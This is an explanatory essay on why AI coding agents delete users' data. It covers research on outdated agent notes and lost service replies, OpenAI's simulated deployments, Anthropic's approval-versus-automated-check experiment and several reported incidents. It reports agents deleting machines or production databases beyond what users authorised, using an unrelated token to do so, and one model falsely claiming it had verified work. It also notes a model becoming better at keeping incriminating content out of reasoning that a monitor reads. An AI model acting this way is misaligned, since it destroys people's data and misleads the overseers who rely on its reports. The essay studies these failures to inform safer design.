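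| Relevant note | Correct and safe result | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Missing | 45.3% | 9.3% |

The agent completed few tasks without the note, but it was much less dangerous with no information than with wrong information. A person who knows they don't know where the backups are will probably look before deleting anything, and the agent seems to behave similarly.

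An agent told to inspect the workspace can still act unsafely, because it may check many files and miss the one fact its command depends on. In a further comparison, Peng and colleagues prompted the agent to inspect the workspace and refresh its information, but let it choose what to inspect and when. The agent followed the prompt in 105 of 150 runs. Across all 150 runs, it took an unsafe action in 15.3%, and only 42.0% ended correctly.

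StateWise, the system that Peng and colleagues built, looks for that fact by planning the action again with one note changed or removed. If the plan changes, the system checks that note against the machine, or asks the developer when the answer depends on what the developer intends. It then corrects the note and makes a new plan. When the notes were wrong at the start, StateWise reached a correct and safe result in 93.3% of the 150 tasks and took no unsafe actions. The correction also lasted through sequences of four related tasks, in which agents completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly with StateWise, compared with 1.0% when the note was left uncorrected.

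The researchers planted every wrong note, so 42.7% is the risk when a relevant note is wrong, not the risk in an ordinary task. To see whether the problem occurs in practice, they sampled 100 real coding sessions. A language model flagged 60 possible cases in which an agent had kept relying on outdated information, and 40 remained after a check of the quoted passages and their order. The consequences included failed tasks, corrections by the user and unsafe changes. This is decent evidence that outdated information causes problems in real use, though it gives little indication of how often the result is destructive.

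### When the reply goes missing

An agent can also lose track of the machine's state after its own last command. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) studies cases where a command takes effect but the reply never arrives. Suppose an agent asks a storage service to delete the oldest backup, and the service deletes it, but the connection fails before the agent gets confirmation. The agent sees only that the request timed out, just as it would if the request had never arrived. If it tries again, it deletes the second-oldest backup too, but if it doesn't retry after a timeout, it may leave the job undone in cases where the request really was lost.

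Wang calls this operational ambiguity and defines it for two possible histories, h and h′. In simplified notation, with O for what the agent observes and S for the set of safe next steps:

**O(h) = O(h′) and S(h) ∩ S(h′) = ∅**

The first part means that the agent observes the same thing after either history. The second means that no next step is safe after both. A more capable language model may guess better which history occurred, but it cannot be sure of acting correctly, because nothing it observes distinguishes the two.

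The service can solve this by letting the agent find out what happened, for example by listing the remaining backups, or by making repeated requests harmless. Repeating "delete the backup from 3 March" removes only that backup, whereas "delete the oldest backup" removes another one each time.

Wang tested different interfaces between the agent and the service with three language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Each comparison changed only the interface and kept the task, the fault and the language model the same. When replies went missing, an interface designed for safe repetition reduced duplicated actions by 56.9 percentage points. When the agent's information was out of date or its permission had changed, safeguards in the interface reduced unsafe changes by 50 percentage points.

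The third kind of fault was a false report, in which the service announced success when the requested change hadn't happened, or failure when it had. Letting an agent check the actual result reduced its wrong claims about the outcome by 27.8 points, though the benefit varied widely between language models. A wrong claim can harm a user as much as the original fault, because someone who reads that a backup is complete may then delete the source files.

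Wang chose situations in which these faults were certain to occur, and warns that the results don't show how common the faults are. Missing replies are probably a bigger problem with cloud storage and remote databases than with an `rm` command on the user's own computer, where the shell nearly always returns a result. The experiments show that some errors that look like poor judgement by a language model occur because a service didn't return information the model needed.

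### Simulated deployments

All these tests use tasks or faults that researchers selected. To estimate how a new language model will behave in ordinary work, OpenAI instead gives it the opening part of real coding sessions from inside the company and has it continue from there. The original machine has changed since those sessions, so another language model simulates it, using a copy of the code from that time and examples of how the tools responded. A monitoring system then rates the new model's actions on a scale from 0 to 4.

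Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Severity 4 means actions that are part of a wider plan against the user's interests, which OpenAI has not seen from GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation is fairly realistic. When a language model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

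GPT-5.6 Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar rise when its own staff began using Sol, though it describes the absolute rates as low. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to eagerness to finish a task and to treating anything as allowed unless the user has clearly forbidden it. It also suspects that Sol's greater persistence contributed, especially at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use widely.

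In one case from this internal use, a user had given permission to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software on a server), which the system card calls 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It stopped processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of project files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped when the user objected.

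Sol had the technical skill to do the cleanup, and the request was unusually precise about scope, but Sol responded badly when the request didn't match the machine. Its search found nothing, so it looked for something else to delete, as the software did in the story about Xerox PARC. The missing names should have made Sol doubt either the user's picture of the machines or its own, and a single question would have settled which was wrong.

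OpenAI reports another internal case in which Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it hadn't. No faulty service had misled it in this case. Yet in simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, so improvement in conversation doesn't guarantee improvement in agents. OpenAI also cautions that work inside the company differs from work outside it. Outside the company, GPT-5.6 was involved in deletions of users' home folders.

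OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the next release after Sol, received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra was also significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in tests that imitated web browsing and office work. Part of the improvement may be due to Sol being unusually weak. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes Sol as a lot worse in this respect than Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

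In the GPT-5.6 simulation, the monitor judged behaviour by reading the language model's written reasoning. If it judged Astra the same way, it could have missed some misbehaviour, because OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. However, a deletion is harder to hide than a bad intention, and the browsing and office tests also show improvement, so most of the drop in flags probably reflects better behaviour.

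### One error in 10,000 tasks

A low error rate can still cause many accidents. Suppose an agent writes a wrong destructive command once in every 10,000 tasks, or 100 times in a million tasks on average. If 90% of those commands run and 20% of those that run cause permanent loss, as in the invented example used earlier, 18 of the million tasks end in permanent data loss. If each of the 35 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work gave an agent one task a week, the same rates would produce about 3,500 wrong commands and 630 permanent losses weekly.

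At the same rate, one person who gives an agent 20 tasks on each of 250 working days makes 5,000 requests a year and has about a 39% chance of at least one wrong destructive command. They could easily go a year without seeing one and conclude that it doesn't happen.

An agent that completes a small test without errors may still be unreliable. If it completes n independent tasks without an error, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level.

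| Tasks without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors per million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 in 50 | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The 150 tasks that StateWise completed without an unsafe action belong in the first row. They are good evidence that checking notes helps, but they cannot show that the remaining risk is small enough for millions of users.

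OpenAI's simulation of 54,000 tasks is large enough to detect errors that occur once in 10,000 tasks. But it would contain only about five wrong destructive commands at that rate, and a fall from five to three could easily be chance. The flags also cover other misbehaviour, such as uploading sensitive data or getting around security controls, so their number could halve while the number of deletions stayed the same.

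## Whether people catch a dangerous command before it runs

A wrong destructive command does no harm if the user refuses it. By default, Claude Code relied on users to refuse such commands until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing approval prompts with an automated check on its Pro, Max and Team plans. To support the change, Anthropic published an experiment in which most people had approved a dangerous command.

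### One planted command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved it.

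The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, in which a separate language model decides whether a command may run, blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the remaining cells can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
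| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers rarely caught dangerous commands that the software check missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked and 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to recognise as dangerous too.

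Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. Repetition probably explains much of the fall, though people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. Repetition can't explain all the approvals, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

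The experiment doesn't show how many harmless commands the check would have blocked, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a separate test in which an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, so blocking everything is unlikely to explain the result.

### Which way the setting pushes the result

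With this many testers, chance alone would change the 13.6% figure by only about two percentage points either way, but the setting could change it much more.

The testers probably approved more commands because they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Someone with their own thesis in the folder would probably check more carefully. *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, a study of security messages, states that people take more risks in a laboratory experiment than in daily life. The testers may also have wanted to finish the task and collect their pay.

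Other features of the study probably raised the refusal rate. People tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake can look ordinary, such as a `find` command whose pattern is slightly too broad.

The testers were professionals, so the result doesn't measure how lay users would respond. Non-experts are less likely to recognise a dangerous command, which would lower the refusal rate, but they might also refuse anything that looks alarming, which would raise it. Refusing every unfamiliar command would stop some dangerous ones, but also much of the agent's useful work.

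Anthropic also sells the product that contains the check, and it published the experiment to justify making the check the default. It could have chosen a setting or a set of commands that favours its product, which would lower the testers' figure or raise the check's. But the gap is very large. Even if the testers had refused four times as many commands, they would have stopped only 54%. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but only an extreme bias would put the testers ahead of the check.

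The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He would rather run agents without access to anything they could badly damage.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use, and takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it, because most commands deserve approval.

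Suppose two users are each asked to approve 10,000 commands, of which ten are dangerous, 290 are harmless but unwanted, and 9,700 are fine. One user reads every command, while the other refuses 300 at random.

| | Prompts approved | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|---|
| User who reads everything | 97% | 10 of 10 |
| User who refuses at random | 97% | 0.3 of 10, on average |

A perfectly attentive user could approve more than 97% of commands. If the ten dangerous commands were the only ones worth refusing, the right approval rate would be 99.9%. So the rise from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier could mean either that people had become less careful or that the language model had started to propose better commands. The planted command is a better test of attention, because the experimenters knew it was dangerous.

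Among Claude Code users, 62% have either used the setting that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code it receives, so they allowed almost anything.

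These groups overlap, and someone who clicked "don't ask again" once may still see most prompts. But the figures show that many users had given up at least some of the protection. They also make the 97% harder to interpret, because it covers only the prompts that people still saw.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the command.

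### What developers report about their own habits

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the prompts defeat the purpose of working faster because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

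In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If the testers in Anthropic's experiment had the same habit, it didn't help most of them. The two studies had different participants, but people often overestimate how careful they are, and a survey can't correct for that.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful about approving its commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, which is not a reliable difference. A deleted folder may leave no trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code afterwards can't replace reading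 the command before it runs.

Warning people about incidents may not help much either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more problems and approve more prompts. Knowing about accidents is unlikely to make people careless, so the two groups probably differ in some way that the survey didn't measure.

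Developers who made a habit of inspecting diffs, which show the exact lines a change adds or removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

### People who don't work in software

The closest evidence on non-experts is Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and other errands. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language and named the data, recipient or amount involved.

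One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse each of the agent's actions. They refused the seven unrequested actions 59.6% of the time, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. However, 12 of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

These participants weren't necessarily more careful than the professional testers. They had only 18 decisions to make and nothing else to do, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so refusing was a normal part of the task. They also read a description of what would happen instead of a line of code. On the other hand, some of the unrequested actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed and some users would welcome. The two percentages therefore measure different things, but the contrast suggests that people can refuse much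 more often when they understand the prompt and have reason to expect a problem.

A second group of 44 users had help from a language model, which handled eight actions itself and referred ten to the user. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, but users approved 46% of the unrequested ones. An automated check can therefore refer every doubtful case to a person and still stop only about half of the unwanted actions.

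Yan also let a third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, including deletion. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Of the 29 people asked about the timesheet, 17 approved its permanent deletion. People in all three groups reported feeling very much in control.

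### Habituation to warnings

Researchers were studying why people ignore computer warnings long before AI agents. Much of the explanation is habituation, a weaker response to something a person has encountered many times. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tracked habituation over three weeks in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018).

Researchers secretly controlled an app store and asked 102 students to download and rate three phone apps from it every weekday. Before each download, the store showed a warning that listed the permissions the app wanted. Four permissions were off limits, including permission to delete the user's photos, and the students had to pass a quiz on identifying them before starting. About a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission.

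At first the students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always had the same design refused only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in colour, symbols or animation still refused 76%. When the study ended, the students rated the forbidden permissions as much more worrying than the safe ones, so they hadn't forgotten the rule. Some of their caution returned after a day or more without a warning.

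The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, whereas someone using a coding agent may see dozens or hundreds, very few of them dangerous. Both the greater number of warnings and the rarity of danger should make habituation worse. But even at the end, the students did much better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, probably because they knew exactly what to look for and "Delete your photos" is easy to understand.

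Other experiments used a more extreme version of the planted command. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) studied ways to direct people's eyes to the important part of a security message. In one of its experiments, as Vance and colleagues summarise it, people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its content changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), found that showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to a third. The similarity between 14% and 13.6% is a coincidence, but the same mechanism may well explain both results.

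*The Fog of Warnings* reports that people who had got used to a frequent, harmless notification unrelated to security paid less attention to a security warning they had never seen before, and were less likely to obey it. The paper attributes this to the similarity of the messages, not to fatigue. An agent that uses the same box to ask about running a test and deleting a folder could have this effect, since each harmless request gives the user practice in clicking "approve".

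### Why people reject plans more often

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the work the agent intends to do. People may read plans more carefully because they usually see them before the work starts, while they are still thinking about the goal, and because plans describe the work in terms closer to the original request. Plans are also less frequent than commands, so people have less chance to get used to them.

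*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that plans and diffs give a reviewer the most information, while the usual approval prompt, a raw command on one line, gives very little. Even a short command can be impossible to judge. Approving `python3 setup.py` means approving whatever code is in that file, which the prompt doesn't show.

But users may reject a plan for reasons other than danger, such as finding it too elaborate or thinking of something else they want. Refusing a command halfway through a task is also more disruptive than rejecting a plan. The 39% therefore shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a destructive step. An experiment could test whether they would by planting such a step in a plan, as Anthropic did with the command.

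A plan can also be too general to reveal a mistake in scope. "Remove old logs from /logs" could mean deleting 12 files or 47, and the user may not be able to tell which from the text of the command.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses pairs of tasks with the same request and the same command, which is harmful in one workspace and safe in the other. Automated approvers that relied on the text blocked the command in both workspaces, since the text was the same in both. Approvers that could observe the command's effects did better, which is one argument for showing users a preview of those effects.

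### When the user never sees the command

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that the automated check would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. Many people who use these apps have never used a command line. For them, the check will determine whether an action is too risky, and they usually won't see the command.

In Claude Code, the check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a command approved. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage re-examines it. The check must also determine whether the user authorised the action. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name, the check should block the deletion because that job might belong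 to someone else.

Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check, which missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

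Even a 17% miss rate would be much better than relying on people who approve nearly everything. In the earlier invented example, letting 17% of wrong destructive commands run instead of 90% would cut permanent losses from 1.8 to 0.34 per 10,000 requests. A user who reads and understands every command might do better than the check, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But few non-experts could understand every command, so most of them lose little protection when the prompts are removed.

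Weaker evidence from real sessions points the same way. Anthropic had a language model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flagged 1,000 of every million manual sessions and 3,000 of every million automated ones, the same percentages would mean 63 serious cases per million manual sessions and 72 per million automated ones. The check would then look slightly worse. If the system flagged both kinds equally often, the check would look much better. Users also chose their own mode, and people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier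 work.

One limit of the check matters particularly to non-experts. Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the project folder without running the check, on the grounds that the user can review those edits through version control. That is reasonable for a programmer, but someone with a folder of letters and spreadsheets probably has no version control, so it would be a problem if the other apps made the same exception.

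The check also compares the command with the request, so it offers little protection when the request is based on a mistake. If a user explicitly asks Claude to delete a folder because they wrongly believe there is a copy elsewhere, the request is good evidence of consent, and the check isn't designed to find out whether the copy exists. An approval prompt might not help either, but it would give the user another chance to notice the mistake.

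When the check blocks an action, Claude may find another route or ask the user for permission. In Claude Code, manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. A user who hasn't seen a command for weeks could then have to review one that was just blocked as too risky, without recent practice in reading commands.

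## Incidents in which the agent was wrong about the machine

When a wrong command gets past both the user and any automated check, the main evidence is usually an account by the person who lost the data. Like the old complaints about Unix, such an account can show how a loss happened, or at least that it could happen, but not how often such losses happen. Collecting more accounts helps less than one might expect.

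Incident catalogues have their own rules for what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database groups cases with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one reported, so a hundred similar deletions could appear as a single entry. Its *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* records a loss involving Google's agent and rests on one news article, so the "Reportedly" in the title is appropriate. The OECD's monitor gathers incidents from the news automatically. Its *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) combines the same loss with a separate security flaw that could let attackers steal data. If these catalogues listed twice as many deletions next year, the cause could be more accidents or just more news coverage.

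### What an agent's confession is worth

Many accounts include an apology from the agent. After losing a user's files in July 2025, Gemini CLI wrote "I have failed you completely and catastrophically" and referred to its own "gross incompetence". The language model generated these sentences after the event, from the text of the session and the user's complaint. They aren't a record of what led to the earlier commands.

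The message also included a diagnosis that the command to create a folder had "likely failed silently" and that the files had gone to an unknown location. The word "likely" suggests that the diagnosis was an inference from the text of the session, so it may be wrong.

Programmers argued about agents' explanations of their own actions in a thread on the forum Hacker News, copied by frontpage. One thought it pointless to ask an agent why it did something, because it would only play the part of a person answering the question. Another replied that a language model can reread a long session much faster than the user can, and may find, for instance, that it never received a command's full output. A third said that if a user makes up a session and asks the agent why it acted that way, it will give plausible reasons for things it never did.

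These points are compatible because a confession usually includes claims about both what happened and why. Anyone with the log can check a claim such as "The command returned an error." But if the agent would also write "I was careless" about an invented session, that statement is no evidence of why the real one went wrong. Reasoning that the agent wrote before a command is somewhat better evidence, since the language model had that text available when it generated the command.

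### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

The user in that case was Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, who was comparing Gemini CLI with Claude Code. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes him describing himself as a "curious product manager", not a developer. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move its files to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

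The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was running in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. Vanlightly reconstructs the next steps from the transcript in *Remediation*. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and moved the files to a folder that didn't exist. It then listed the original folder, saw no files and declared this stage complete. This check could not have revealed the problem, because the original folder would be empty whether the move had succeeded or destroyed the files, so the agent needed to list the destination.

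The usual explanation of the loss comes from Gupta's own analysis, which the AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) repeats. The Windows command `move` both moves and renames files. If the destination is a folder, the file goes into it. If nothing of that name exists, the file takes the name instead. Suppose a user wants to move three chapters of a book to a folder called `archive`, one level up.

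| Command | If the folder `archive` exists | If nothing called `archive` exists |
|---|---|---|
| `move ch1.txt ..\archive` | Chapter 1 goes into the folder | Chapter 1 becomes a file called `archive` |
| `move ch2.txt ..\archive` | Chapter 2 joins it | Chapter 2 replaces that file, and chapter 1 is lost |
| `move ch3.txt ..\archive` | Chapter 3 joins them | Chapter 3 replaces that file, and chapter 2 is lost |

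In the right-hand column, the user ends up with one file, which contains chapter 3 under a different name. With 100 files, 99 would be lost.

This explanation doesn't fit the evidence very well. Gupta cited Microsoft's documentation for what happens when the destination is missing, but Microsoft's page about `move` doesn't cover that case. Microsoft does say there that the command prompts for confirmation before overwriting a file, unless it runs from a batch script (a saved list of commands) or someone has turned the prompt off. The second and third rows are therefore correct only if the agent's software ran the commands in a way that suppressed the prompt.

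The command in the log, `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, also differed from those in the table because it covers all the files at once. One commenter on Hacker News wrote that Windows will not move several files to a single file name, and another wrote that it creates the missing folder. Neither behavior would overwrite anything. It is also uncertain which command ran, because the log came from PowerShell, a newer Windows shell in which `move` runs a different command from the one on Microsoft's page.

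The best objection to Gupta's explanation came from a commenter who had read the log. If each file had overwritten the one before, a single file called "anuraag_xyz project" should have remained on the desktop, but no such file appeared in the output. Gupta had written that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows tool worked and that AI had helped him write the explanation, but press accounts then repeated it as fact.

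The log is good evidence that the agent had lost track of the files, but weak evidence of where they went. Some may have survived. The agent wrote that security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder, so it had tried to put the files in a place it could not inspect. One commenter suspected that the same restrictions had made the first command fail.

The overwriting in the table is still a danger on Linux. If the folder is missing, three separate `mv` commands would by default overwrite two of the chapters without prompting the user. A single `mv` command with all three files would instead fail with an error, leaving the chapters intact.

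Gupta asked the agent to undo the move, but the agent failed. Vanlightly points out that an agent with false information about the machine will rely on it again when attempting a repair, and would prefer that the agent not try. None of the published accounts describes a recovery, but the loss was probably small because Gupta had been working in a separate folder for experiments.

### Claude Code and the 614 links

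In September 2026, a software developer was using Claude Code to repair a program that analysed historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA, he told the agent to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave his working files alone. The first 10 of the repair's 11 tasks went smoothly.

The last task was to rebuild a test copy called the mirror, which contained 614 junctions to the developer's working files. A junction is a Windows link that looks and behaves like a folder but shows the contents of a folder somewhere else. To clear out the old mirror first, the agent used a clean-up script it had written itself, according to the French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes plus...*. The script treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the files it found through them.

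In a smaller, hypothetical example, a mirror holds 12 files of its own and one junction to a working folder with 80 files. A script that recognises the junction removes the 12 files and the link, but one that fails to recognise it removes the 80 working files as well. The mirror is gone in both cases, so checking that it has disappeared wouldn't show whether the working files survived.

In the real case, the script deleted about 55,550 files. Roughly 7,300 were supposed to be deleted, and 48,218 were working files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* gives the time as 103 seconds, an average of more than 450 working files a second. At that rate, the developer would have lost about 4,700 working files even if he had stopped the script after ten seconds.

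The agent understood the request. The developer had explicitly told it not to touch the working files, and it was trying to clear only the copy. Such an instruction protects files only if the agent can tell which files it is about to delete.

The developer couldn't restore his files from Git, because the script had destroyed its stored versions too. When he described the loss on Reddit, most replies blamed him for not following basic precautions. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, calls the incident a "classic case" of taking a foolish risk and discovering the result. The criticism is partly fair. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that he had no remote backup. The script would probably not have reached one. But he had version control, which many people would have considered enough.

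After finishing, the agent told him, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something." This message was much more useful than Gemini's apology, because data from a deleted file often stays on the disk until the computer overwrites it, so a user who stops work immediately has a better chance of recovering it. Some Reddit users suggested recovery software, or the older versions of files that Windows sometimes keeps. SC Media UK describes the project's file history as unrecoverable, but it is unclear from the coverage whether he recovered any of the working files by other means.

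All the press coverage relies on his one post, which is no longer online, so the articles are not independent evidence. TechRadar's headline includes the word "allegedly". The mechanism is still easy to believe, and anyone with a spare Windows computer can test it by creating a junction, running a script that follows it and checking what disappears. The number of deleted files is harder to confirm.

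### GPT-5.6 and the two home folders

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI found in tests that the model took unwanted destructive actions more often than its predecessor. In July 2026, several users reported that it had deleted their files. Willison quotes an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI that concerns the `HOME` variable.

A variable is a name that stands for a value. On Linux and Mac computers, `HOME` normally stands for the user's home folder, which usually contains their documents, photos and settings. When a command includes `$HOME`, the shell replaces it with the variable's current value before the command starts, a step called variable expansion. If Ana's home folder is `/home/ana`, the shell turns `ls "$HOME"` into `ls /home/ana`, and the `ls` program never receives the word `HOME`.

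Many programs store settings in the home folder, so an agent running a test might temporarily point `HOME` to an empty folder to keep the test from altering the user's real settings. When the test ends, the agent should delete the temporary folder. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 sometimes deleted the real home folder instead.

Sottiaux didn't give the exact commands, but the mistake is easy to make. Suppose the agent tries to use `/tmp/test` as Ana's temporary home folder and then delete it. In the table, `export` sets the variable for later commands in the same shell.

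| What the agent runs | What `rm` deletes |
|---|---|
| `export HOME=/tmp/test`, then `rm -rf "$HOME"` in the same shell | `/tmp/test` |
| The same two commands, each in a new shell | `/home/ana` |
| `HOME=/tmp/test rm -rf "$HOME"` | `/home/ana` |

In the middle row, the new value disappears when the first shell closes, and the second shell starts with the original value. Whether this happens depends on how the agent's software runs commands, which the text of the commands doesn't show.

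In the last row, the shell expands `$HOME` while it still has the old value and applies the new value only to the program it is about to start, so `rm` receives `/home/ana`. This row is more deceptive because the line seems to set the variable and then use it. Like the extra space in Norman's `rm paper *`, this is a mistake about the order in which the shell does things, and `rm` itself works correctly.

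According to Sottiaux, the deletions most commonly happened when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without its sandbox or its automatic review of actions. The language model supplied the wrong command, and either safeguard might have stopped it. Running without them raised one of the three chances multiplied earlier, the chance that a wrong command would run.

OpenAI could look for what several cases had in common, so its explanation is better evidence of the mechanism than any one user's story, but it is also the company's account of its own product. Sottiaux called the deletion an "honest mistake". That is a judgement about the language model's intentions, and the mechanism neither depends on it nor proves it. He mentioned "a handful of reports" but gave no figure for how many people used these settings or how many lost files without telling OpenAI.

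Similar accidents have happened with Anthropic's language models. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a "variable collision", which generally means two parts of a program use the same name for different things. Anthropic's safety system had automatically switched the session to an older language model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion, and the article suggests that this may have contributed. Users may therefore also be wrong about which language model is handling their files.

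### PocketOS and the shared token

PocketOS makes reservation software for rental businesses. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, published an account of how an agent had deleted the company's live database. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the programming tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of a service where developers test changes. Customers use the production environment, which holds the real data.

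According to Crane, the agent hit a problem with login credentials and tried to solve it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk provided by a hosting company. It needed a token, a string of characters that gives a program permission to use a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage the company's web addresses and hadn't realised that it also allowed deletions throughout the company's account.

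The volume belonged to production. The agent later wrote to Crane that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Like any confession, this explanation may be inaccurate, but it fits the rest of the account, since deleting the live database would not have helped with the staging task.

The hosting company, Railway, kept the volume's backups with the volume, so the same request deleted both. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours and lists lost reservations and customer records among the harms. Its AI-written summary doesn't mention that Railway later announced it had restored the data. A researcher counting permanent losses from the OECD's summaries would wrongly include this one.

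Crane was blaming his suppliers and Railway had a reputation to protect, so both had reasons to tell the story in their own favour. But if the data came back, a usable copy must have survived somewhere that neither Crane nor the agent could reach, which made it a better backup than the ones Crane knew about.

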